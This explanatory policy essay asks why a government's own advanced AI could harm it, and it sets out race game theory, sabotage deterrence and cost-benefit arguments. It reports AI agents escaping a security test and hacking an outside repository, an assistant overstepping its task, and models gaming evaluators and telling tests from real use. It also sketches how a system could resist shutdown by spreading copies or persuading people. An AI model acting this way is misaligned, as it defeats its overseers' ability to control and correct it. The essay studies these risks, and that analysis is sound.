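# How a National Government Comes to See Advanced AI as a Threat to Itself

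## What officials are being asked to understand

Governments have several reasons to worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It may displace workers or help criminals, and a rival state may obtain the best systems first. Some researchers and officials also worry that very capable AI may harm the state that builds it, whatever that state's rivals do. People often express this claim, called the backfire argument for short, by saying that the technology could "blow up in your face". The idiom fits because the failure would harm whoever built the system, but it misleadingly suggests a single, obvious event. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control might operate for weeks before anyone noticed.

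### The terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than thirty countries and international bodies, uses "general-purpose AI" to mean systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Advanced AI means the most capable of these, such as a system that takes a one-line request, writes the program, runs it and fixes what fails. Superintelligence is a further, still hypothetical stage in which AI far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Such a system could, for example, out-think a whole ministry, including its scientific advisers.

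Misuse is harm that people do using AI. For example, a person with little laboratory training could get an AI system's help in designing a pathogen. An international group of scientists raised this danger in April 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. The Indian Express' *'We need to slow down'* (2026) describes a case from Australia in which a user asked an AI assistant to book an exclusive gym class. The assistant exploited a software bug and reportedly removed another member from the waiting list, which the user had not told it to do.

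Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot readily stop or correct them. In the summer of 2026, for example, AI agents (systems that take actions with little human oversight) broke out of a security test at the developer OpenAI and hacked into Hugging Face, an outside repository of AI models and code. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for worse cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The break-in does not meet their definition.

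Longtermism is the view that effects on people in the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in today's decisions. A longtermist might rank preventing human extinction above every other public good because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. Many officials have heard warnings about AI alongside longtermist arguments, but that doesn't settle whether the backfire argument depends on longtermism.

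The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters in practice for governments. Police and intelligence services already know how to look for the people behind misuse, but a loss of control may involve no enemy. The system at fault may be one that the country's own companies built and its own government departments deployed.

### Five propositions

Someone who understands the backfire argument has taken in five separate propositions:

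1. AI may soon become far more capable than it is now.
2. Developers train its behaviour into it; they do not write that behaviour line by line.
3. Developers cannot yet guarantee that it does what they intend.
4. A failure can harm the developing state before it harms anyone else.
5. Being ahead of rivals does not remove that danger.

Officials are being asked to understand how fast AI is improving. Bengio and colleagues report that at the start of 2025, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person under ten minutes, and a year later they could finish some that take about half an hour. The length of task that agents can manage has doubled about every seven months on average since 2019. These figures use evidence from before December 2025 and are already old. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI which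 builds better AI without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He was citing a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and advises the state on their risks.

The first proposition uses the word "may" because the pace of AI progress is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or stops, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically. An official only needs to consider a large jump likely enough to plan for, and does not have to believe any particular forecast.

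Developers train AI models instead of writing out their instructions, which makes the models' behavior harder to explain. When ordinary software misbehaves, an engineer can look for the faulty line in instructions that somebody wrote. A current AI model is a network of simple processing units, arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. Developers feed it a very large number of examples, and each time its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths a little. After enough rounds, the outputs become useful. The result is billions or trillions of numbers, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. If a minister asks which rule made a system do something, there may be no such rule.

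Training can also teach the wrong lesson. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to a location rather than to collect the coin, and its training record could not have shown this because both goals had produced the same behaviour until then. In another experiment, developers used feedback from human evaluators as a stand-in for correctness. The AI systems became better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers.

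Judgments about safety therefore have to rest mostly on testing, and testing is weak. Manufacturers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Computer scientists can offer no comparable figure for the chance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, Bengio and colleagues write, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it appears. The AI Security Institute wrote in its November letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will suffice for much more capable systems. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed loss-of-control risk assessment as a research priority, along with verification, which means checking that a system works as specified.

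None of this is a prediction that the systems will fail. Officials misunderstand "no guarantee" if they take it to mean either certain disaster or just the ordinary caution of engineers.

A state that develops advanced AI could be the first to suffer from it, mostly because it is nearest to the technology. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a deployment that affect how dangerous it is: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A state that leads in AI and adopts it quickly is likely to score high on all three, with the newest systems running in its own data centres, banks and ministries. The proposition is only that such a state can be harmed first, and it leaves open how probable or severe the harm is.

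The last proposition goes against the habits of foreign policy. In June 2025 Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told the US House committee on competition with China that America was in two AI races. One was the contest for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted America to win. The other was a race to superintelligence, which "cannot be won – only survived". He reasoned that such a system could wreck power grids or empty bank accounts if it were in the wrong hands or lacked guardrails. Who finishes first affects only whose hands it is in. A lead could in principle give time for safety work, but racing tends to use that time up. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* adds that existing safety techniques might stop working as models improve at racing speed.

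### Holding some of the five and not others

People in government often accept some of these propositions without the others. The most common split, at least in public statements from Washington, is to fear a rival's AI and say nothing about one's own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to South China Morning Post's *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). In the same week, Senator Jim Banks called the contest a moral race as well as an economic and security one, in remarks his office published (2026).

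An official may fear a Chinese superintelligence for either of two reasons. One is the belief that nobody could control it, in which case it is hard to see why an American one would be safer. The other is the belief that Beijing would control it and use it against the United States. The second belief is coherent and may be the more common one, but it assumes that developers can make an advanced AI system obey them. An official who holds it accepts that AI will be powerful but rejects, perhaps without having considered it, the claim that developers cannot yet guarantee how AI will behave.

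*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns against superintelligence, describes frequent meetings with Washington policymakers who think the companies have their AI under control. It also relays an unnamed adviser's impression, from June 2025, that most of Congress did not believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. This testimony comes from advocates, is partly second-hand and is more than a year old, so it cannot show how widespread either view is now. It does show two separate doubts, one about whether control is a problem and the other about whether superintelligence is coming. A briefing on the pace of AI progress would do little to address the first.

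A more capable AI system that is just as unreliable as a chatbot could be dangerous if it had access to a payments network. Some officials miss this because they have watched a chatbot invent a legal citation, rightly see it as unreliable, and conclude that AI is too unreliable to be dangerous.

It is hard to tell from public statements which of these groups an official belongs to. Representative John Moolenaar chaired the hearing at which Beall spoke of two races. At a 2026 hearing of the same committee, Moolenaar called it essential to keep "a decisive lead in the AI race", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. He may have forgotten Beall's warning or rejected it. He may just as easily have meant the commercial race, which Beall also wanted America to win, in which case the two men don't disagree.

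### Comprehension, agreement and action

It is easy to confuse whether an official understands the argument, whether they accept it, and whether they have done anything about it.

Comprehension means being able to state the argument in a form its supporters would recognise and say which of the five propositions a critic would attack. Agreement means judging the argument correct, or likely enough to matter. Action means using the powers of an office, such as money, law, appointments, orders and negotiation. An official can do any one of these without the others.

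An official can understand the argument about loss of control and reasonably disagree with it. Bengio and colleagues report that experts are divided. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others hold that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A minister who sides with the second group for the same reasons has understood the argument. To someone without the background, the division can look like confusion. In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for British policymakers, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) contrasted AI with climate science, where most experts agree on the main risks, and warned that the lack of such agreement in AI could stall useful policy. Understanding the argument therefore includes knowing which parts of it experts dispute.

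The public positions of the leaders of Britain and the United States reveal little about how well they understand AI. Donald Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that post alongside Burnham's warning. The post shows that Trump does not intend to add other guardrails, but it is no evidence either way on whether he could explain why an AI system might escape its developer.

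Burnham's case looks like the opposite one and needs the same care. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that humans "must always retain control over AI systems", which is good evidence that he agrees with the goal. When he told the committee that AI was outrunning oversight, he was quoting his institute's letter, and a politician can read out an adviser's sentence without following the reasoning behind it. On action, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. His proposed guardrails, including human control and independent assessment of developers, await an international agreement that he hopes to reach in November 2027.

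Officials can also act on a different understanding of the threat. In the week before Burnham's appearance, a cyberattack took parts of the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he told the committee that the attackers had used AI tools. Orders to strengthen the state's cyber defences followed. An official could give those orders out of concern about misuse alone, without ever having heard of misalignment.

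### Who "a government" is

A government is made up of many people, so it is too simple to say that it does or does not "get" AI. Sada El-Balad's *تحذيرات بريطانية من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي مع اقترابه من تجاوز السيطرة البشرية* relays the Guardian's account of the aftermath of the benefits attack, in which many separate people appear.

The head of government spoke for the country, ordered an inquiry into the breach and talked to the chiefs of the AI companies. A head of government can set priorities across every department but depends on others for nearly all the technical content. Pat McFadden, the minister whose department was under attack, answered to Parliament for it. He called the attack deliberate and malicious but declined to name a culprit. Ministers like him hold budgets and run services, and they encounter AI mainly when it helps or breaks those services. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's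 most senior civil servant, was assigned to review cyber defences in all departments.

Security officials see AI used in attacks. According to Burnham's figures, the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Its staff therefore know in detail how AI is misused, but have no particular insight into what happens inside an AI laboratory. Regulators know their own sectors. The Bank of England, which supervises banks, warned of risks from frontier AI in the same period, but its powers are limited to finance. Legislators can question ministers in public, pass laws and approve spending, but most of them have to cover AI along with everything else.

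The technical staff are the people most likely to hold all five propositions at once, and they have the least power to act on them. The AI Security Institute can test models and write to the prime minister, but Burnham decided to read the letter's conclusion to Parliament and to keep the words "though remain highly uncertain". The number of such staff a state has is also a political choice. The American counterpart, which has "Super Intelligence" in its name, has about an eighth of the British institute's budget, WSOC-TV reported. Other experts work further from ministers, such as David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British research agency that is state-funded but independent of them. In January 2026 he spoke of a large gap in understanding between government and the AI companies, according to TRT Haber's *Güvenlik uzmanından yapay zeka uyarısı*.

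Some important knowledge is missing from all of these offices. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, complained after the attack that no single body was responsible for a minimum standard of digital resilience across departments, and that the state did not clearly know the size of its own digital estate. Specialists in AI models cannot supply that information, and without it nobody in government can say how much damage a failure of the country's own AI would do.

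## Why a state could be harmed by its own AI

The backfire argument joins those five propositions into a sequence of events. A state hurries to build very capable AI, which leaves its developers less time for checks that are already weak. One of their systems then stops following instructions and damages the state's own networks, armed forces, economy or institutions. A critic can reject any one step and accept the others, so it helps to consider each separately.

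### From haste to damage

Governments rush to develop AI when they believe that being first is worth a great deal. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most human thinking at least as well as people can. In such a race, safety work competes with faster development for time and money. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race would also make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that secrecy would stifle public debate about the risks.

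A government in a hurry may also accept more danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials afraid of falling behind might tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the first atomic test, which some Manhattan Project scientists feared would ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of that at three in a million, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower.

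Weak assurance matters most when models improve quickly, and the extreme case is AI that does AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a human one. If together they sped up progress only tenfold, ten years of development would fit into one. Nobody could safely rehearse the later stages, because a full-scale rehearsal would be as dangerous as the real thing. Hendrycks and colleagues judge, without giving a calculation, that losing control in an all-out attempt is "highly likely and the default".

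Experts disagree about whether a poorly controlled system might go on to resist its owners. The argument for concern is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal could therefore have reason to seek both, even if it were neither malicious nor conscious. Rendall and colleagues borrow Stephen Hawking's comparison to an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. They also cite a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

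Rendall and colleagues think that a superintelligence could prevent its own shutdown by spreading copies of itself through the internet or by persuading people to leave it running.

A state can also lose control of AI without the systems rebelling. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and armed forces that automate one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until people have lost the skills to take over again and a shutdown would cut off their livelihoods. If the systems then did something unwanted, the state would find that it could not stop them. This scenario is the easiest for a sceptical official to accept because it requires neither superintelligence nor a sudden leap in capability. One person could also deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards.

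A state's own AI could harm it by escaping control or by becoming too essential to remove. An escaped system could steal money online, as North Korea's hackers have stolen billions. It could also pay for computers to run more copies of itself and search private messages for blackmail material. Rendall and colleagues relay a suggestion that the system could send its own code, with instructions, to hostile governments and promise them world domination. If commanders came to rely on automated defences, removing them would leave the country outmatched. The economy might also come to depend on AI as it does on the power grid, so that turning it off would do immense damage.

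An AI could also damage the state's authority without disobeying anyone. AI Frontiers asks how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled a system stronger than the world's armies, or how a court could enforce a ruling against it. One corrupt official, a coup or a successful hack might be enough to end American democracy. Strictly speaking, this is misuse by insiders, since the AI does what its controllers want, but the state would still have built the system used to overthrow it.

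### Turning the case for racing against itself

Advocates of an AI race usually justify it by how much the winner would gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that governments are rational and know what is at stake, and examine what else follows.

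If advocates of racing are right that AI could give one country a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be as bad for the developer as for anyone else. A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can presumably defeat those of the country that built it. Losing control would also be more likely. Rivals would keep up if AI improved gradually, so a decisive advantage depends on a very rapid jump in capability, which leaves hardly any time to work out how to control the result. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is overall.

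The two add that a rival might attack American data centres to stop the project, and that the project's success would concentrate power at home. The AI Frontiers article, adapted from the same report, uses the history of nuclear weapons to make the case to a policy audience. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than it had ever been. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at between one in three and even.

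Anyone who believes in the decisive advantage will find the argument about severity hard to reject. The argument about likelihood is weaker, because having little time for safety work raises the danger by an unknown amount. Neither argument will persuade an official who never believed in a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the dominant view in American politics in 2024 was that the country should keep a general technological lead over China, and that this need not involve a race to superintelligence.

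### An illustration with two states

Even if two governments both saw the danger, each might still race because the other might. Game theorists distinguish two situations of this kind. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Many commentators describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that its dangers make it a trust dilemma. (The small payoff table they print seems to contain a slip. Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, it rewards a state for holding back even against a racing rival, which contradicts their own definition.)

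In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. A state that takes the lead and keeps control of its AI gets +10, and its rival gets −10. If either state loses control, both get −100. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The chance of losing control is q1 if one state races and q2 if both do.

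If the rival holds back, racing brings the state +10 with probability 1 − q1 and −100 with probability q1, an average of 10 − 110 × q1. Holding back brings 0, so racing is the better choice only if q1 is below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

Now suppose the rival races. If the state races too, the possible +10 and −10 cancel out, leaving an average of −100 × q2. If it holds back, it gets −10 when the rival keeps control and −100 when the rival does not, an average of −10 − 90 × q1. Racing is the better choice if q2 is below 0.1 + 0.9 × q1. With q1 at 20%, that limit is 28%.

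| What happens | The state's average payoff if q1 = 5% and q2 = 10% | The state's average payoff if q1 = 20% and q2 = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| The state races alone | +4.5 | −12 |
| The rival races alone | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | −10 | −25 |

At the lower risks, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4.5 against 0) or races (−10 against −14.5), so both race and each ends up with −10. At the higher risks, racing alone is worse than joint restraint, so neither government wants to start. But if one starts, the other still does slightly better by joining in than by holding back (−25 against −28). A state with a racing rival already bears most of the danger, so its choice depends on how much risk it would add by racing too. When q1 is 20%, racing remains the better choice unless it adds more than 8 percentage points.

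Believing the backfire argument can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma without ending the race, but it changes how much trust the two sides need. With the higher risks in the table, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will too. If the risks were only 10% and 12%, that chance would have to be more than 87.5%. AI Frontiers similarly argues that the worse a race would be, the more flaws governments can accept in their methods of checking on each other.

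However, both governments have to be persuaded. If one believes the higher risk estimates and the other the lower ones, the unpersuaded government races anyway. The persuaded one then does better by racing too, even though it expects this to go badly.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates the first threshold as the benefit of winning divided by the sum of that benefit and the harm of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The harm of losing to a rival is not in the formula, so fear of defeat cannot make it worthwhile to race against a rival that is holding back. That fear matters a great deal once the rival is racing.

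### What the formal models add

The illustration takes the chances of losing control as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition raises them. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. "Enmity" measures how much the teams mind losing to each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as they would mind a disaster).

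In the model, if enmity and the capability ceiling are both set to 1, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster when neither knows its own capability or the other's. The chance rises to 67% when both capabilities are known to both teams, because a leader that can see a close competitor cuts safety to stay ahead. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers their figures to zero and 42%. The inputs are arbitrary, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show how much of the danger can come from rivalry alone.

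The finding about information complicates any plan for the United States and China to inspect each other's AI projects, because inspectors would need to find out whether a rival is racing without revealing how close it is to winning.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than defeat by the most hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. In their model, a state either pauses, which is safe but slow, or races, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. They base the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers. They ask how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the benefit of a safe win, before pausing serves a state's own interest.

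The paper's formulas give two thresholds for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It should pause even while its rival races if catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, the states face the trust dilemma, in which each should pause only if the other does. Both thresholds fall if winning matters less, or if the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible at all.

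The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its algebra is still correct. Its claim that governments increasingly see the danger is weaker, because it rests on events such as the 2023 Bletchley summit and the founding of AI safety institutes, and a government can found an institute cheaply while still racing to develop advanced AI.

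RAND, an American research organisation, has published models that tend towards the opposite conclusion. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, so restraint can only mean proceeding more carefully. It finds that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends another model to include risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. These risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

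These models disagree less than their titles suggest. In all of them, cooperation becomes easier as governments perceive more danger. They also share the weakness of treating each country as one rational player. Roussel and colleagues point out that a party facing an election every four years may choose what helps it win, even if something else would be better for the country.

### Deterrence by sabotage

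Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying on threats rather than trust. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, if a state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They have a motive to do so because the state could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everybody, or keep control and dictate terms to everybody else. Sabotage might begin with covertly spoiling a model's training and could extend to physical attacks on data centres.

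They think this standoff already roughly exists, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they want states to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Besides deterrence, they propose that states keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and continue to compete economically and militarily.

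In the two-state illustration, racing alone was worth +4.5 at the lower risks. Suppose a state that holds back can sabotage a racing rival four times out of five, and that sabotage leaves the racer with −5 instead. Racing alone is then worth −3.1 on average, which is worse than joint restraint. Holding back against a racing rival improves from −14.5 to −2.9, which is better than the −10 from racing as well. Each state therefore does better by holding back whatever the other does, even if neither has changed its mind about loss of control. This calculation leaves out the chance that sabotage starts a war.

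Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat to attack a rival's AI project is credible. Analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop such a project. A missile strike on a data centre would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over activity that looks harmless from outside. A government might take that risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, but governments that dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to be watching for it. Deterrence therefore depends on officials already understanding much of the argument that a state's own AI could harm it. It also does little to prevent gradual dependence on AI, because no rival would attack a country for automating its tax office.

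Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement that each side can verify. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary moratorium would be ineffective, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody has a reliable way to check compliance. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, and that no economy depends on superintelligence yet. Arms control has succeeded under those conditions. The first claim looks doubtful, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe several superintelligence projects that large corporations already fund, and an inspector would have to separate such a project from the company's ordinary business. Rendall and colleagues see a further long-term problem, because better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

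### How likely a loss of control is

Many people who reject the backfire argument think the event it describes is too unlikely or too distant to plan for. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of one. Rendall and colleagues answer that people once found viruses hard to conceive of too, and biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This is a fair reply to someone who puts the probability at zero, but it doesn't help an official who needs to estimate that probability.

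Surveys have collected opinions on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, an event with no precedent. According to Roussel and colleagues, the median forecast is often around 5%, and between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on that scale.

In the two-state illustration, the median forecast of 5% is below the 9.1% threshold, so a government that applied it to those payoffs would race. If the government thought a loss of control was 20 times as bad as a lead is good, instead of ten times, the threshold would drop to 4.8% and it would hold back. Two ministers who agree about the probability can therefore disagree about whether to race, because they differ on how bad a loss of control would be. Calling a loss of control "unlikely" is not enough to justify racing, since even a low probability can exceed the threshold if the harm is large enough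 relative to the benefit of a lead.

A more thorough objection comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change slowly however fast the inventions come. They also see AI as a tool that people can control without drastic policies. Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre have similarly argued that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, a point Rendall and colleagues acknowledge.

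If this is right, sudden loss of control to a superintelligence becomes much less plausible, but the case for racing also weakens. A technology that spreads slowly gives rivals time to catch up, and Katzke and Futerman observe that the first developer would then be unlikely to gain a decisive military advantage. An official who uses the normal-technology view to dismiss the danger cannot consistently argue for a crash programme on the grounds that the winner takes all.

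Slow adoption also protects some places better than others. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system, but the developer's own computers run it from the first day, and the incidents of 2026 started there. A normal technology could also create the danger of gradual dependence. The objection weakens the claim that everything could go wrong at once much more than the claim that a state can come to harm through AI it cannot readily correct.

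### Falling behind

Many officials would accept all of this and still say that losing to China is worse. In 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded to a public call for a ban on superintelligence by warning that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

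In the two-state illustration, this objection strengthens the case for racing only against a rival that is also racing. If a rival's controlled lead means a loss of 50 instead of 10, a state still should not race against a rival that is holding back unless q1 is below 9.1%. Against a racing rival, however, the highest tolerable q2 rises from 28% to 50% when q1 is 20%. If defeat means a loss of 100, the same as losing control, racing against a racing rival is always better than holding back unless disaster is certain.

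A government may fully understand the backfire argument and still race to build superintelligence, as Katzke and Futerman concede. In their example, a government thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it does not build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. It races because it prefers a 10% chance of losing control to a 20% chance of an equally bad outcome.

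A state's decision can change if it revises its estimate of how bad defeat would be or of what its rival will do. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The losing side would then keep its ultimate protection. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage, in part because spies could soon wipe it out.

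Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Public behaviour is limited evidence about a programme that a government would want to hide. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted.

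### Spending the lead on safety

Some people accept the danger but conclude that a responsible country should get well ahead and then slow down. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right, for instance by putting more work into preventing misalignment at the critical moment. It could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

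Formal models give this some support. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead. Under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a clear lead can also favor caution. If one state leads by 0.2 on their scale, where racing gives a boost of 0.15, and catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader's best choice is to pause, even though the state behind it races. The overall chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%.

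The same formulas show that pausing cuts the leader's own chance of winning from 88% to 62%. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would accept that reduction. They judge that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

A large lead may also be hard to obtain. Katzke and Futerman reason that China would refrain from attacking a visible American project only if it thought it had a good chance of winning the race. That would require a close contest, in which neither country had a large lead. Strict secrecy might avoid the problem, but they doubt that a country could hide such a large project. If spies stole the finished model, a rival could close most of the gap with little effort, and the leader could lose any time it had set aside for safety.

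## Whether the argument depends on caring about the far future

The two-state illustration counted only harm to the two states, and none of its numbers included people who have not been born. But an official who first heard the warning from longtermists, and found their philosophy strange, may assume that the warning depends on that philosophy.

### How AI risk became a longtermist cause

Longtermists worry about AI because of how many people could live in the future. If humanity survives, future people could outnumber everyone alive today many times over, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction can look more valuable than anything else a government does. Karpf's *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* describes this reasoning in order to attack it, and singles out hostile AI among the dangers it leads longtermists to worry about.

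Money and jobs strengthened the link. Müller and Spielkamp trace some of the connections in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. The foundation Open Philanthropy, which has roots in the effective altruism movement, directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its technology policy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of access, but not of what Katz or Heinrich believed about future generations.

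Some people who worried about AI also disliked its association with the far future. Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, complained that effective altruists advertised themselves with the far future while funding work on the next few decades. He cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that forecast is right, the people at risk are "you and everyone you know". An advocate who begins with descendants in the year 30,000 invites an argument about what we owe them, which distracts from the more important question of whether the danger is real.

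### What an ordinary cost-benefit test finds

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, makes the same point in terms a finance ministry would recognise. It argues that the American government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. Neither writer is hostile to longtermism. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, and Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

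They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's probability estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, there is at least a 17% chance that one of them happens, or about 1.85% per decade. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each person would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such an event. Americans therefore face about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

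The next step is to put a price on reducing that risk. Suppose people will pay $700 each to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Ten thousand of them would together pay $7 million, and this would prevent one death on average. Economists call the $7 million the value of a statistical life. American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs, and use it to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

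Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. On average, this would save 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Agencies also discount future benefits, counting them for less than present ones. The benefit falls to $646 billion if it all arrives at the end of the decade and is discounted at 7% a year, the highest rate in the official guidance. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, so the benefits exceed the cost even if no one else is counted.

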